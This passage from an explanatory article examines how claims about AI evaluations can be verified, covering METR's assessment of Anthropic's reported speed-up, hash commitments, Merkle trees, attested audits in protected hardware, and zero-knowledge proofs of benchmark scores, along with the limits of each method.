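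News reports also differ on the staff surveys. Infobae reports that employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, whereas The Indian Express reports an average of about 12 times among users of the most capable internal model. Whichever account is correct, METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and individual productivity is different from a company's rate of progress.

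Infobae also reports METR's estimate that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. Even ignoring the uncertainty, that figure can be read in two ways. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives a factor of 1.72 from AI alone, while using a logarithmic scale gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The difference is small here but would be larger for a greater acceleration.

### Fixing a secret file in advance

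Suppose Anthropic releases the missing scores in 2028. Readers would want to know that these are the same scores METR saw in 2026. A hash published in 2026 would settle the matter. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and it works in four steps:

1. The owner of the file draws a long random value, say 256 bits, and puts it in front of the file.
2. The owner hashes the two together and publishes the digest, with a date, somewhere the owner can't quietly edit.
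3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, the owner hands over the file and the random value.
4. The reader hashes them again and compares the digests.

The random value protects short or predictable contents. The SHA-256 digest of the letter A begins 559aead0 and that of B begins df7e70e5, so if a test maker published a plain digest of each multiple-choice answer, anyone could hash the four letters and recover the answer key. Similarly, if a single number is redacted from an otherwise public page, an outsider can try every plausible number until the digest matches. With 256 random bits in front of the contents, there are far too many combinations to try.

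A test maker can also reveal part of a committed test if it made the commitment with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, it hashes each question with a separate random value, then hashes the digests together in pairs, repeating until one digest is left, which it publishes. For a test of 1,024 questions, the maker can prove that a given question belonged to the original set by revealing that question, its random value and ten other digests. An auditor could then inspect just 50 questions picked at random. If 5 percent of the test's questions were faulty, the auditor would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one.

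A cryptographic commitment takes negligible computation, regardless of the model's size. MLCommons could commit to its secret prompts this way, and METR could commit to its 100-page report without revealing any of it. But a commitment guarantees only that the file hasn't changed. The owner may have filled it with false data, may refuse to reveal it, or may have committed to several versions and then revealed the most convenient one. Committing to a test set also doesn't show that anyone ran the test, or that the developer hadn't seen the questions.

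### Running the test in protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses the case where a developer won't hand over its model and an auditor won't hand over its questions. Both send their secrets to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that is meant to be closed even to the machine's owner. In outline, the audit runs like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the benchmark and grade the answers, and both inspect it.
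2. The program starts inside the protected area. The hardware hashes it and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends the model's weights and the auditor sends the questions, encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
4. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and computes the score.
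5. The hardware signs a record with the score and the three digests, which identify the code, the data and the model.

A reader checks the signature and compares the digests with those the two sides published earlier. The signed record shows that this program, given these questions and these weights, produced this score. If the developer later serves the model from similar hardware, users can also check that it is the model the auditor tested. Ordinary APIs don't allow this check, so outsiders have to trust the model's name.

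The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. The model runs normally, without the huge extra calculations that a mathematical proof requires. Size is a practical limit because the protection for a very large model has to cover many chips and the connections between them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, while one with a trillion needs 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 graphics chips offer protected computing, which makes larger audits more realistic.

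*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the reader still has to trust the hardware. In BadRAM, an attack disclosed in 2024, researchers used equipment costing about $10 to make a memory module report a false size to the processor, which let them bypass the protections on AMD servers. AMD issued a fix, but physical access still matters because an AI developer may own the machine that is meant to keep data secret from it. Somebody also has to check the agreed program, since one that leaked the questions or counted empty answers as safe would still get a valid signature.

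### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then proves a statement of this form:

"I know weights W that match the published commitment, and running W on test T gives score S."

The proof shows the reader that the statement is true without revealing anything else about W. To make one, the developer rewrites every step of the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, runs the model, and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. The conversion to whole numbers usually requires rounding the weights, so the version in the proof may answer slightly differently from the one on sale.

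Checking a result can take much less computation than producing it, because a random test exposes wrong answers. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that A × B = C, the checker picks a random column of numbers v and compares A × (B × v) with C × v. If C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ, provided the numbers in v come from a large enough range. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing A × B the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. In this simple version, the checker sees all three tables, but proof systems for language models use related checks on committed numbers, so the tables stay hidden.

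In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues proposed a way to prove whole benchmark results with public test data while keeping the model's weights private. The difficulty is the amount of computation the developer would have to do. That year, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, the 12,000 official AILuminate prompts would take 125 days on one machine like theirs, even if a single proof covered each complete answer. Many machines could share the work, but the largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the automated judges' runs would need proofs too.

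The reader no longer has to trust the developer's computers, but still has to trust the cryptography, the software that translates the model into equations, and the choice of what to prove. A commitment to the weights doesn't show that customers get the same model unless the developer also proves that the answers it sends them came from those weights.

### A correct score on a bad test

The three methods leave different gaps:

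| Method | What it guarantees | Whom or what the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file is the same as on the date of the commitment | The owner, for the file's contents and for opening it |
| Attested audit | The named program produced the score from the named data and model | The chip maker, the physical security of the machine and the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give the stated score under the stated calculation | The cryptography and the translation of the model into equations |

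All of these methods would work equally well on a useless test. If OpenAI had run SWE-bench Verified in protected hardware, the signed record would have confirmed the score, but the 82 unfair problems would still have rejected correct solutions. Reliable signatures could even make matters worse if readers took "verified" to mean that the test was sound. A developer could also run 20 attested audits and publish only the best one. Preventing this would require the developer to announce each audit in advance and account for every result.

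Anthropic could commit to its benchmark scores and prove that two fitted lines give a ratio of 1.9, since that is a small calculation. But METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the speed-up can't be proved this way, because it draws on interviews, internal documents and evidence with several plausible readings, and there is no agreed formula for combining them. A second, independent group of reviewers with the same access as METR would do more to test that conclusion. thezvi goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full report.
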